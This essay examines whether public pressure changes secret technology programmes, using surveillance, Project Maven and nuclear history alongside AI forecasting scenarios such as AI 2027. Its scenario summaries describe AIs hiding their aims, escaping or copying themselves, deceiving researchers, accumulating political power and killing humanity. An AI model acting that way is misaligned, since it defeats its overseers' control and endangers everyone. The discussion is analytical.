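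On 5 June 2013 *The Guardian* published a secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked the order. That month the Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans considered the tracking of phone records acceptable in investigating terrorism, while 41% did not. On Pew's broader question about the collection of telephone and internet data, approval fell from 50% in July to 40% in January 2014, while disapproval rose from 44% to 53%.

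In July 2013 the House rejected an amendment to end the bulk collection of phone records, by 217 votes to 205. A reform bill failed in the Senate in November 2014 with 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed to end debate. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorised the programme, and on 1 June the section expired. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. From that November the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask the surveillance court for specific ones.

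Without Snowden, Congress would probably have renewed section 215, as it had in 2011. It is less clear how much public opinion added to the effect of the leak. The expiry date was the reformers' greatest advantage, because defenders of the programme had to win a vote to keep any of it. The disclosures achieved less where no such date was close. The NSA went on collecting foreigners' internet communications from American companies, including their messages with Americans, and Congress renewed that power in January 2018.

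### Google employees and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to develop software that could recognise people and objects in drone footage. Google worked on it quietly until *Gizmodo* reported the contract in March 2018. Within a month more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen eventually resigned. On 1 June a senior executive told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

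This was the fastest success, and it came from the route open to the fewest people. Google depended on engineers whom its competitors were eager to hire, so even a few resignations were a credible threat. The employees changed Google's decision for several years, but the company dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. They hardly changed the military's decision, because the Pentagon did not depend on Google. Other contractors took over the work, including the data company Palantir, which won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million in 2024.

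### Does public opinion move policy?

*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), by the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, measured how often policy moves with opinion, which case studies cannot show. They searched all repeated American poll questions from 1935 to 1979, found 357 clear shifts in opinion, and checked what policy had done up to a year after the later poll. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in 33%. When policy did move, it moved with opinion about two times in three, compared with one in two expected by chance. Agreement was more common when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Page and Shapiro thought that opinion was often a cause of the policy change, but acknowledged that events or politicians could have moved both.

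Martin Gilens and Page reached a bleaker conclusion in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 questions from polls between 1981 and 2002 that asked whether people favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income Americans and among the richest tenth, counted which major interest groups were for and against, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. The views of middle-income people predicted policy when considered alone, but that effect almost vanished when Gilens and Page considered all three groups together, while the effects of the affluent and of interest groups remained strong. A change had about an 18% chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance if four in five did.

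Critics have used the same data to dispute how much this matters. Middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, and the correlation between their preferences was 0.78, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those questions, the outcome matched the affluent majority's view 53% of the time and the middle-income majority's view 47% of the time. Omar Bashir, reviewing the result in 2015, added that the statistical model explains little of the variation in policy and could understate any influence the middle has. Gilens and Page reply that people who get what they want because richer people want it too have no influence of their own. That is a fair point, but with so few disagreements the data cannot show that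 the middle has no influence either.

Both sides agree that inertia is powerful. Gilens and Page found that even when four in five Americans favoured a change, they got it only about 43% of the time. This helps explain why the freeze failed in the Senate despite 72% support, and why the expiry of section 215 was so useful to its critics.

Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies in 2003 and found that public opinion had a measurable effect on policy in about three-quarters of the tests, and a larger effect on issues people cared about. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated opinion on 39 policies in all 50 American states for *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). State policy matched the majority's view only about half the time, and an issue's salience was among the strongest influences on whether it did. The people who care about an issue can be a minority, as they were on missile defence.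 When a later administration proposed a new shield, Gallup found that 41% would be upset if the decision went against them, with 28% in favour of the shield and 13% opposed. The other 59% had no opinion or were willing to leave it to politicians.

None of these studies can include a secret programme, because pollsters do not ask about programmes they have never heard of. The studies' averages therefore apply to AI policy that the public can see, and probably overstate the influence of public opinion on projects that governments hide.

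### How long did change take?

The table lists these cases beside the atomic ones. They were chosen partly because they are famous. Public fights that achieved something are easier to remember than programmes that met no resistance, and programmes that are still secret cannot appear at all, so the table probably makes the public look more effective than it usually is. A smaller bias runs the other way, because officials sometimes drop a plan when they expect an outcry, and this rarely leaves a record.

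| Case | Did the public know? | Main route | Result | Time from disclosure to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | No | None | Untouched | No change before use |
| Control of atomic energy, 1945–46 | Yes, from Hiroshima | Legislature, lobbied by scientists | Reshaped: civilian control | 1 year |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | In part, from November 1949 | None that worked | Untouched | No change |
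| Atmospheric tests, 1954–63 | Yes, from the Bravo fallout | Protest | Reshaped: tests went underground | 9 years |
| Sentinel and Safeguard, 1967–72 | Yes | Local refusal, then legislature | Reshaped: sites moved, then capped | 1.3 years to the move, 4.5 to the cap |
| Nuclear freeze, 1980–87 | Yes | Protest, ballots, legislature | No freeze; effect on later treaties disputed | 7 years, if the 1987 treaty counts |
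| Total Information Awareness, 2002–03 | Yes, widely from November 2002 | Legislature | Stopped in name; parts survived | 0.8 years |
| Bulk phone records, 2001–15 | In part from 2006, fully from 2013 | Leak, then courts and legislature | Reshaped: companies keep the records | 2 years from Snowden, 9 from the first reports |
| Project Maven, 2017–18 | Google's part, from March 2018 | Employees' refusal | Google left; project continued | 0.2 years |

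The decisive events of *AI 2027* take nine months, and the newspaper story that alarms the public appears only about two months before the end. Google's employees took three months to change the company's position on Project Maven, and Congress took ten to close a surveillance office with few defenders in Washington. The other campaigns in this section took a year or more.

The delay matters less if people learn of a project early. The Army did not expect the first Sentinel base to be ready until October 1972, so residents who read the Army's list in November 1967 had almost five years to object before any missile was due to be in place. By contrast, OpenBrain's model already exists when the public hears about it.

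## 2021 to early 2025: the public in the first detailed scenarios

Before *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, four well-known texts gave dates for a fast arrival of advanced AI. Citizens act in two of them: a 2021 story by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, and a 2025 scenario by the blogger L Rudolf L. In the other two, an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner and a short story by Joshua Clymer, the AI or other people make the decisions.

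### Kokotajlo's story of 2021

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined each year from 2022 to 2026 in turn, building on the year before. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In his scenario, companies build chatbots, then learn to run them for longer and in teams, and by 2026 AI assistants do useful work. Meanwhile, governments, campaigns and websites train AI to shift people's opinions, and the internet splits into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda.

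In 2024 a "growing, bipartisan movement" forms against these trends. Russia and others weaken it by setting people who fear censorship against people who fear foreign interference, which is easy because America is already polarised. By 2026 several countries have rules against AI propaganda, but the rules are full of gaps and often poorly enforced. Kokotajlo doesn't say whether the movement led to the rules, so it's unclear whether they would exist without it. By then the American government is paralysed because the same propaganda has shaped its politicians. Voters affect the government in this scenario only through their divisions.

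Users have more success with companies. When a chatbot offends some group, people share screenshots, and the company trains it to stop. Some companies try to prevent their chatbots from claiming to have feelings, but users find the result boring and work around the restriction, so the companies settle for a disclaimer. Some chief executives don't want chatbots to say things that could encourage higher taxes or regulation, and employees who object win some of those arguments. These decisions are all about what chatbots say, and people outside the companies have no comparable influence over which models get built. In 2025, a million people who play the board game Diplomacy for fun also help to train the next generation of AI by serving as its opponents.

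In Kokotajlo's scenario, the public also ignores a warning. In 2025 researchers find that some AIs will press a "kill all humans" button or lie about how dangerous a proposed AI is. The press covers it, but people aren't shocked, because researchers can just as easily contrive situations in which the AIs refuse to press the button or explain that Islam is true. The evidence is public, but people can't tell how much weight to give it.

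*What 2026 looks like* ends before AI takes over. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that the takeover happens in his unfinished draft of 2027, and that he stopped because he found it difficult and confusing to write. He described the technical trends as the skeleton and the story as the flesh on it. If so, the election, the movement and the rules could probably all have gone differently without preventing the takeover he had in mind.

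### How its claims about the public turned out

By 2026 every date in the published story had arrived. Kokotajlo went through the story in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Collier (2026) for the magazine *Asterisk*.

| Claim in the 2021 story | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris wins the presidency (mentioned in passing) | 2024 | Wrong: Donald Trump won |
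| Campaigns and foreign states use AI persuasion on a large scale | 2024 | "Basically missed", in Kokotajlo's words |
| A bipartisan movement opposes AI propaganda and censorship | 2024 | Little sign of one, and much less propaganda to oppose |
| Researchers contrive tests in which AIs behave alarmingly, and the results settle nothing | 2025 | Right, according to Collier |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Too low: billions, by Kokotajlo's count |
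| The American left and right live on separate internets | 2026 | Wrong |
| Countries have patchy rules on AI propaganda | 2026 | Right in outline; American states, for example, have differing laws on faked election videos |
| Some workers lose their jobs to automation, much as in the past | 2026 | Too vague to mark |

Neither Kokotajlo nor Scott Alexander is a neutral judge of Kokotajlo's story. Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and praised the earlier story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. But he also says that the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen, which is easier to believe than their praise because it counts against their own side.

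Kokotajlo is unsure why he was wrong. He used to say that governments, companies and parties had been slower to exploit the technology than he feared, but he now doubts that. He thinks he may have extrapolated too far from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to him to moderate discussion from a left-wing position, which later went out of fashion. Some of the companies began supporting Trump. Conservatives did not have to build their own internet because Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many left-wing users stayed on it. Collier's explanation is that people rarely change their core political beliefs and that developers have found it hard to make a chatbot partisan. Kokotajlo replies that a competent propagandist would bias a chatbot only slightly, so that outsiders wouldn't notice. He thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted or close to nothing.

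That reply makes the claim almost impossible to check. It also leaves a gap in the story, because manipulation was Kokotajlo's main explanation for why an alarmed public got so little from its government. Without manipulation, something else has to explain the public's weakness, and *AI 2027* relies mostly on secrecy and speed.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that the American government would run some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The last stage would take place in a SCIF, a secure room for handling classified information. The chapter *The Project* argues that private companies can't develop superintelligence safely because their security is too weak to keep rivals from stealing it and competition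 pushes safety aside. He considers a government project both necessary and inevitable.

The government gets involved because of the race with other countries. Voters don't ask for the project and can't stop it, and the argument includes no public action that changes a decision. If the project resembled its wartime model, most citizens and most of Congress would learn about it afterwards.

Funding weakens that comparison. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress to spend trillions of dollars. General Groves could hide the cost of the atomic bomb, but nobody could hide trillions in a federal budget of about $7 trillion a year. Congress would have to vote on the money more or less openly, and a project that began in 2028 would start during a presidential campaign. Citizens might still know only that the project existed and not what its experts were advising, as happened with the hydrogen bomb.

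The project has not yet appeared in the form he described. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach (2026) checked the essays and found that by 21 May 2026 the AI companies had not merged, Congress had not approved the trillions in funding, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to set up the project. Export controls had loosened. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts Dubach examined had come true, had gained support or were on course. Dubach calls the political verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later.

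Aschenbrenner recommended some of these political items, so they don't all count as failed predictions. Still, Kokotajlo's record has the same pattern. He predicted that AIs would write notes to themselves and work in teams, and roughly when, but he got the propaganda, the separate internets and the election wrong. Two writers are a small sample, but both did well on technology by asking what the obvious next step was with the technology at hand, and that method may not work for voters and politicians. A good record on technology is therefore not enough reason to trust a writer's predictions about the public as much.

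### Clymer's hidden takeover

The story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) begins in early 2025. An AI company uses its models to improve their successors, and one of these, U3, takes over much of the company's research. Some people worry that they can't follow U3's reasoning or be sure of its aims, but the company largely ignores them because of competition between companies and between countries. U3, which is hiding its own aims, becomes superintelligent, secretly gains control of the company's computers, and brings about a war and the release of biological weapons. The few survivors live in confinement.

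The public suffers the result, and nothing it does affects the choices that lead there. In the earlier cases of secrecy, officials knew what they were hiding and someone could tell the newspapers, as Edward Snowden did when he gave them a court order. In Clymer's story, the company's own staff don't know what U3 intends, so an employee could leak only that some colleagues were worried about a system they couldn't interpret. People in Kokotajlo's 2025 shrug off similar evidence.

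A leak might have helped if it had come early and led to rules that eased the competition. The outcome would then have depended on whether governments were willing to slow their own companies over a suspicion, and in the story those governments are racing each other.

### Rudolf's slower future

L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025-2040* (2025) covers fifteen years, long enough for laws and habits to matter. AI learns to write most software by 2026 and is superhuman at coding and AI research by 2028. But research still needs expensive experiments, and in the early 2030s people still make the real strategic decisions in companies and governments. By about 2040 the future depends less on what people want than on "what propagates fastest".

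By the end of 2025 in this scenario, AI could do most legal work, but in many countries lawyers "barricade themselves" behind laws that forbid it. These laws change the outcome, because firms could otherwise have handed the work to AI. This is the clearest example in the four texts of people using the law to protect themselves. Like the householders near the Sentinel missile sites, the lawyers are a minority with a great deal at stake. The laws help those who already have jobs, but new lawyers and analysts find it harder to get hired, because employers expect AI to do entry-level work and find it much easier not to hire people than to fire them. Regulation also slows the use of AI in medicine. AI is better than the average doctor at the parts of the job that need only knowledge and reasoning, but in 2026 only Singapore and Estonia try AI appointments on any significant scale.

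People who lose their jobs also unintentionally undermine a government policy. Washington tries to restrict tools that prove software correct, to keep them from China. Open-source programmers are only about six months behind, and they advance quickly in 2027 and 2028, partly because thousands of former software engineers and mathematicians have little else to do. By 2028 such proofs take minutes. The restriction would probably have lasted longer if those people had kept their jobs.

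Employees lose their leverage at about the same time, because most competent organisations stop hiring technical staff around 2028. Resignations like those over Project Maven would put little pressure on a company that no longer recruits engineers. Some angry former employees start AI-powered revenge cults, and the more violent cults carry out several assassinations, a plot point that one reader thought too extreme. Most people come to trust AI because it is nearly always right when they use it. Rudolf expects them to notice its political biases and rely on it anyway, as they do with Wikipedia.

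In the scenario's 2030s, ordinary people's protection comes mainly from their leaders. After a power struggle, the Chinese Communist Party commits itself to the permanent existence of at least a billion Han Chinese. In a comment under the scenario, Rudolf put more weight on how leaders see themselves, with American politicians thinking of themselves as freedom-loving and Chinese leaders as guardians of a civilisation. He cited Christopher Brown's *Moral Capital*, a history of the British campaign against slavery. He read it as showing that early opponents acted more because slavery offended Britain's idea of itself as a free country than out of concern for the enslaved. This motive differs from the fear of revolt that Eibl and Hertog found behind Oman's spending on its people. The British example only partly supports him, since hundreds of thousands of ordinary Britons signed petitions against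 the slave trade in 1792, and leaders may care about their self-image partly because the public holds them to it.

### What the writers were interested in, and how fast they thought AI would move

None of the four set out to ask what voters would do. Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which wanted stories for its strategy discussions, and he quoted a colleague in the field asking for one that gave world GDP in every year. Aschenbrenner wrote about national security and has since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode that includes a reading of Clymer's story, introduces him as a technical AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. His story is about how an AI could deceive the people who built it. The absence of citizens from Aschenbrenner's and Clymer's scenarios is therefore weak evidence that citizens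 would be powerless. Rudolf, who gave more thought to jobs and professions, did give citizens a role.

Rudolf also gave them more time. One reader objected that progress in the scenario seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030, and estimated that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after the point the scenario reaches in 2027 or 2028. Rudolf answered that AI research doesn't slow down in his story, though it still has to wait for experiments. People hardly notice the AIs getting smarter because, by then, a lack of intelligence holds up little else. The disagreement affects how long the lawyers' laws would help, since they could protect a career for years on Rudolf's timetable but might matter for only a few months on the reader's.

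## April 2025: the public in AI 2027, up to the committee's vote

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, moves at about the pace Rudolf's reader expected, but its public is much more active than the public in Aschenbrenner's or Clymer's scenarios. Americans march, tell pollsters what they think of OpenBrain and read about a leaked memo in the newspaper, and the White House worries about their anger.

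### The writers and their method

Five people wrote the scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety concerns. Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote their material as a story.

The AI 2027 team started from the present, wrote what they expected up to the middle of 2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They also drew on tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on feedback from dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in the technical work. Their stated goal is "predictive accuracy". In a note quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a discussion on the forum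 LessWrong, they deny hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events they depict never happen.

The method used in AI 2027 is better suited to forecasting AI progress than public opinion. For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, and it describes its forecast for those years as much better grounded than what follows. Its supplements cover timelines, the speed of AI progress, computing power, security and the goals that AIs might develop, but not public opinion. It also does not explain the basis for its approval ratings or the size of its protest, so those figures are best read as informed guesses.

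A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that someone who left OpenAI over safety must disagree with the company about something serious, but may still share most of its assumptions. If so, one would expect the writers to portray the public much as company leaders and officials see it, as a mood to manage, and much of the scenario's account of 2027 does read that way.

### Late 2026: lost jobs and a protest

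In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini in late 2026 at a tenth of the cost of Agent-1. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything that a computer science degree teaches. People who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year. Many people fear that the next wave of AIs will take their jobs, and 10,000 of them protest in Washington, far fewer than the nearly one million who marched for the nuclear freeze in 1982.

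Around the time of the protest, the Department of Defense quietly begins to hire OpenBrain directly for cyber operations, data analysis and research. The protesters are worried about jobs, but the department wants an advantage in cyberwarfare and would have signed the contract even without the protest. In January OpenBrain is training Agent-2, also for reasons unrelated to the protest.

According to a note in AI 2027, the contract is publicly announced, though OpenBrain plays down the announcement. Citizens could therefore have objected to the contract almost a year before it becomes the basis for the Oversight Committee, but AI 2027 describes no objection.

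AI 2027 also omits the congressional elections of November 2026, held around the time of the protest. They don't appear in the main text, notes or appendices, and the first election in the story is the presidential race of 2028. Yet voters in 2026 choose the whole House and a third of the Senate, just as AI has begun to take jobs. By October 2027 Congress is issuing subpoenas, and the legislators most eager to stop AI belong to the opposition party. Because the majority party controls the committees that issue subpoenas, either the opposition won at least one chamber in 2026 or members of the President's own party turned against his policy. In the first case, the voters of 2026 changed an outcome without being credited in the story.

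### Early 2027: about 250 people know

In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there. The company cites such dangers as its reason for not releasing the model, though it also wants to keep Agent-2 working on the company's research. AI 2027 explains in a note on early 2026 that AI safety researchers had long considered automated AI research the most dangerous capability, because it could outrun human supervision. OpenBrain uses this warning as a reason not to inform the public, whose understanding of the technology falls further behind.

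Another note lists the 250 people who do know. Of these, 200 are at OpenBrain, including 140 who work on making the models more capable and 10 who work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. The other 50 are officials: 15 from the White House, 5 from the government's AI Safety Institute, and 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The list includes no member of Congress, though seven were briefed on the Manhattan Project. Several of the 250 also spy for China, so the Chinese leadership learns enough about Agent-2 to steal it in February.

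OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because, by February, the executive branch is basically the only body that can stop it. A note in *AI 2027* gives the reasons for excluding Congress and the courts: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." Congress is too slow only compared with the story's pace of research, and it is out of the loop because officials and the company keep it uninformed. How divided or deferential it is depends partly on whom voters elected three months earlier, in an election the story skips. The same note adds that the White House can help OpenBrain by overriding state laws. State legislatures, where citizens might have been heard more easily, appear nowhere else in the shared storyline.

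That month the President considers nationalising OpenBrain. He defers to advisers from the technology industry, who tell him that a takeover would destroy what makes the company valuable. The public can't influence this decision, because it doesn't know what Agent-2 can do.

By May the President's advisers expect AGI soon and wonder whether it will cause an economic crisis. They take some comfort that OpenBrain has not released its best models, which gives them time before any job losses. Withholding the models also postpones the anger those losses would cause. People, including academics, politicians and journalists, underestimate what is coming partly because of this secrecy and partly because superintelligence sounds like science fiction. This underestimation resembles the public's indifference to alarming test results in Kokotajlo's 2021 story, and it suggests that an earlier leak might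 have achieved less.

### Summer 2027: unpopular and unhindered

In July OpenBrain's American rivals realise they are falling behind and press for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They are too late, because the President supports the company. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini to the public.

Americans use the new model eagerly but dislike the company that makes it. OpenBrain's net approval is −35% (25% approve, 60% disapprove, 15% unsure), and people still see AI as a plot by big technology companies to take their jobs. OpenBrain releases the model to beat its competitors, and nothing in the story suggests that a higher approval rating would have changed its decision.

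In AI 2027, rival companies with money and lobbyists want to slow OpenBrain, and most of the country disapproves of it. The companies and the voters could have worked together, as civil liberties groups from the left and the right did in 2003 when they helped to shut down Total Information Awareness. No politician in the story brings them together, and AI 2027 gives only the President's support for OpenBrain as the reason the companies fail to slow it.

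The public also doesn't know the strongest argument against the release. A week before it, outside evaluators retrain Agent-3-mini on publicly available data about biological weapons and find it alarmingly good at guiding amateurs. The government believes that terrorists who obtained the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI, would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The release goes ahead because the model resists misuse as long as it stays on OpenBrain's servers. When a newspaper reports on a later model's weapons abilities in October, the findings seem to be new to the public. Respondents in July are judging OpenBrain mostly on jobs, without knowing about the weapons tests, much as Americans in January 1950 judged the hydrogen bomb without having read the case against it.

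In August, fifteen months before the next federal election, OpenBrain's net approval rating is falling towards −40%, according to a note. The White House believes it will lose catastrophically to China if it stops, so it keeps racing and placates the public with job training, unemployment insurance and talk of the booming stock market. These programmes are the only clear effect of the public's hostility before October. In practice the White House would need Congress to cover much of the programmes' cost, but AI 2027 describes no vote and no attempt by legislators to demand something in return.

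Officials spend the rest of August on matters that the public doesn't hear about. They wiretap OpenBrain's employees, ask the Pentagon to plan attacks on Chinese data centres, and consider an arms control treaty, though Chinese overtures lead nowhere. They also draw up a plan to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's rivals. AI 2027 notes that this would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted, and suggests buying them off. It doesn't discuss what voters might think.

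### October 2027: the leak and the backlash

In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, an AI better at AI research than any human, is working against them. The company's safety team wants to stop using it until it understands more. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent, a Chinese company, is only two months behind. In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the public hears of Agent-4 for the first time.

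The article causes a massive backlash. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team, and many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. In a poll, 20% of Americans name AI as the most important problem facing the country. A note to one of the endings identifies this as Gallup's question and adds that AI tops the list for the first time. One person in five is enough to lead because the other answers are spread across many problems. Congress did not act on public disapproval in July but does in October, when AI has also become a priority, as the research on salience would suggest.

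The economy explains less of the alarm than one might expect. By October, AI does 25% of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created jobs, and economists disagree about the overall effect. Unemployment has risen by 1% in a year, presumably meaning one percentage point, and is still well within its historical range. AI 2027 gives these figures in a note, as background on legislators who cite job loss, misalignment or dangerous capabilities as reasons to stop AI. Another note includes anti-AI protests by people worried about their jobs, but the protests don't affect any decision. They appear in a list of 2027 news that would once have sounded like science fiction, along with AIs claiming to be sentient and people falling in love with AIs.

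In AI 2027, Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, which have tried for years to turn Americans against AI, add to the backlash. Manipulation is very important in Kokotajlo's 2021 story, but here it gets half a sentence and pushes people towards caution, the side the writers prefer.

### Did the public bring about the Oversight Committee?

The White House responds by expanding its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee. If the whistleblower had kept quiet, there would have been no backlash and no subpoenas, but officials were already nervous before the memo came out because AI had repeatedly surprised them over the past year. AI 2027 gives three reasons for tightening control: the AIs may be misaligned, a private company is becoming too powerful, and people are losing jobs. Officials could have had all three concerns without any news coverage, so some kind of control would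 probably have come anyway.

Without the leak, though, the committee would probably have come later, and a few weeks matter a great deal when OpenBrain is making about a year's progress on algorithms every week. In the race ending, it has Agent-4's successor by November, so a committee that first met in December would have been deciding about a different and more dangerous AI. If the leak did bring the committee forward, it changed an outcome.

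The effect of everyone else's anger is harder to judge. If the whistleblower had taken the memo to the White House instead of the newspaper, officials would have read the same warning and had the same three worries, but they would not have faced a hostile Congress. The best evidence that the backlash mattered is the White House's announcement of the committee, which tells an angry public that OpenBrain was out of control and that the government has now established much-needed oversight. The anger probably made officials act faster and more publicly, but it is less likely to have decided what kind of body they created.

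The committee gives the public very little say. The White House can create it by amending the existing defence contract, without a new law. It has no seats for legislators or independent members, and *AI 2027* doesn't say whether anybody answers the subpoenas. Congress could threaten to defund the contract, but *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion in 2026, so the company could probably carry on without the Pentagon. Cancelling the contract would also remove the committee's legal basis.

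Only one protest before the vote clearly changes a decision. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but backs off after intense protests by the company's employees. Like Google's engineers in 2018, they succeed from inside the company. Their success is odd, because most of them have been unable to contribute usefully since June, and OpenBrain lost little when it dismissed some of their colleagues in May. Perhaps officials feared more leaks, or a disruption while DeepCent was so close, but AI 2027 doesn't explain.

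The chief executive whom the employees saved influences the committee's first big decision. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and closer monitoring as a compromise that would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

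## The two endings of AI 2027 and its 2028 election

In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending, so at least two members vote differently. October 2027 is otherwise the same in both endings. A memo has leaked, Congress has issued subpoenas, and one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem.

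### The same backlash before both votes

*AI 2027* attributes the vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the committee's own fear that Agent-4 is working against its makers, but gives no reason for the vote to continue. Public pressure may be necessary for a slowdown, but it is equally strong in both endings, so it can't explain why they differ. The explanation must lie with the members whose votes change between the endings, perhaps in how much they fear DeepCent, but the scenario doesn't describe them. The slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome, according to the introduction, and that outcome needed a different vote.

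The public pressure may still have been necessary for the slowdown, because it needed to change the mind of only one of the six members who voted for it. If one of them had voted the other way, the committee would have split 5–5. OpenBrain was already using Agent-4, so a tie would probably have left it running, just as a tied Senate vote in 1969 saved the Safeguard missile system. But AI 2027 doesn't show that the backlash changed anyone's vote, and if all six were frightened enough of Agent-4, they would have voted the same way without it.

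The close vote is better read as a judgement that such a committee could go either way than as a prediction of the exact count. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He thinks a specific hypothesis can be worth stating even if it is unlikely.

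*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. If that is right, AI 2027 credits public pressure only in its less likely ending. The vote to slow down would not require a miracle, though, since four of the ten Oversight Committee members want to stop even in the race ending.

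### The race ending

After the vote, OpenBrain tells the public that it is adding safety measures. In practice, it changes a few of the AI's written rules and does some retraining, and the warning signs go away. The researchers who lost the argument keep writing urgent memos, which the company ignores. AI 2027 mentions no second leak, though the first one got Congress involved.

By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. He fears the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and his researchers have frightened him about misalignment. Most Americans support negotiating. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees to continue the race.

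This is the story's clearest case of a majority not getting what it wants. The next election is a year away, and in the slowdown ending the Vice President runs, so the President presumably won't face the voters again. In 1963, fear of nuclear war made both Kennedy and Khrushchev want an agreement, but in the story only the Chinese leader is afraid.

In December the most powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders get direct access to Agent-5, Agent-4's successor. Almost all of them talk to it for hours a day, and those who refuse lose out to rivals who use it. Some of the legislators who wanted to stop AI in October are therefore probably taking its advice by Christmas. AI 2027 doesn't claim that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything, and says in an appendix that the story would still make sense if it were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

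A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. Others ignore them because earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes did not come true. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. That is eleven months before the presidential election, which the race ending never mentions.

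OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Copies of Agent-5 in government manage the resulting job losses so well that workers are "happy to be replaced". Tax revenue soars, and politicians who take Agent-5's advice become unusually generous to people without work. By 2029 most people live on a luxurious basic income, and the few who are still worried can only post angry messages online. In 2030 the AI that replaced Agent-5 gets permission to build on the land where people live, which AI 2027 says would have met resistance earlier. Later that year the AI kills almost everyone.

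Both endings include nearly the same sentence about people being happy to be replaced. The AI in charge in the race ending is planning to kill these people, while the one in the slowdown ending is on their side, so their contentment is no evidence that the AI is safe. Their contentment also ends the anger that had given officials a reason to be careful.

### The slowdown ending before the campaign

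In the slowdown ending, the President and OpenBrain's chief executive announce that they are taking safety very seriously. This doesn't calm people. Some want to shut AI down completely, others want to race faster, and activists call for a basic income or for companies to publish their models. Congress passes a few economic impact payments for workers who have lost their jobs, similar to the cheques the government sent to most households during the COVID pandemic.

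The anger probably led to these emergency payments, since the economic case for them was weak while unemployment was still within its normal range. But they address only the worry about jobs and do nothing for people who want AI stopped.

OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They isolate older copies of Agent-4, ask each the same questions about its research and catch the copies contradicting one another. The company then shuts Agent-4 down. AI 2027 adds in a note that this was enough evidence for OpenBrain's leaders and would have been far more than enough for most people. On that view, ordinary citizens with the same information would have shut it down sooner.

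The slowdown is short. By January 2028 a new model, Safer-2, matches what Agent-4 could do the previous October, and superintelligence arrives in April, about four months later than in the race ending. The delay matters because OpenBrain uses it to build an AI that shares its makers' goals. If the public did change a vote, it helped save almost everyone's life, although most people had wanted AI development to stop and it continued.

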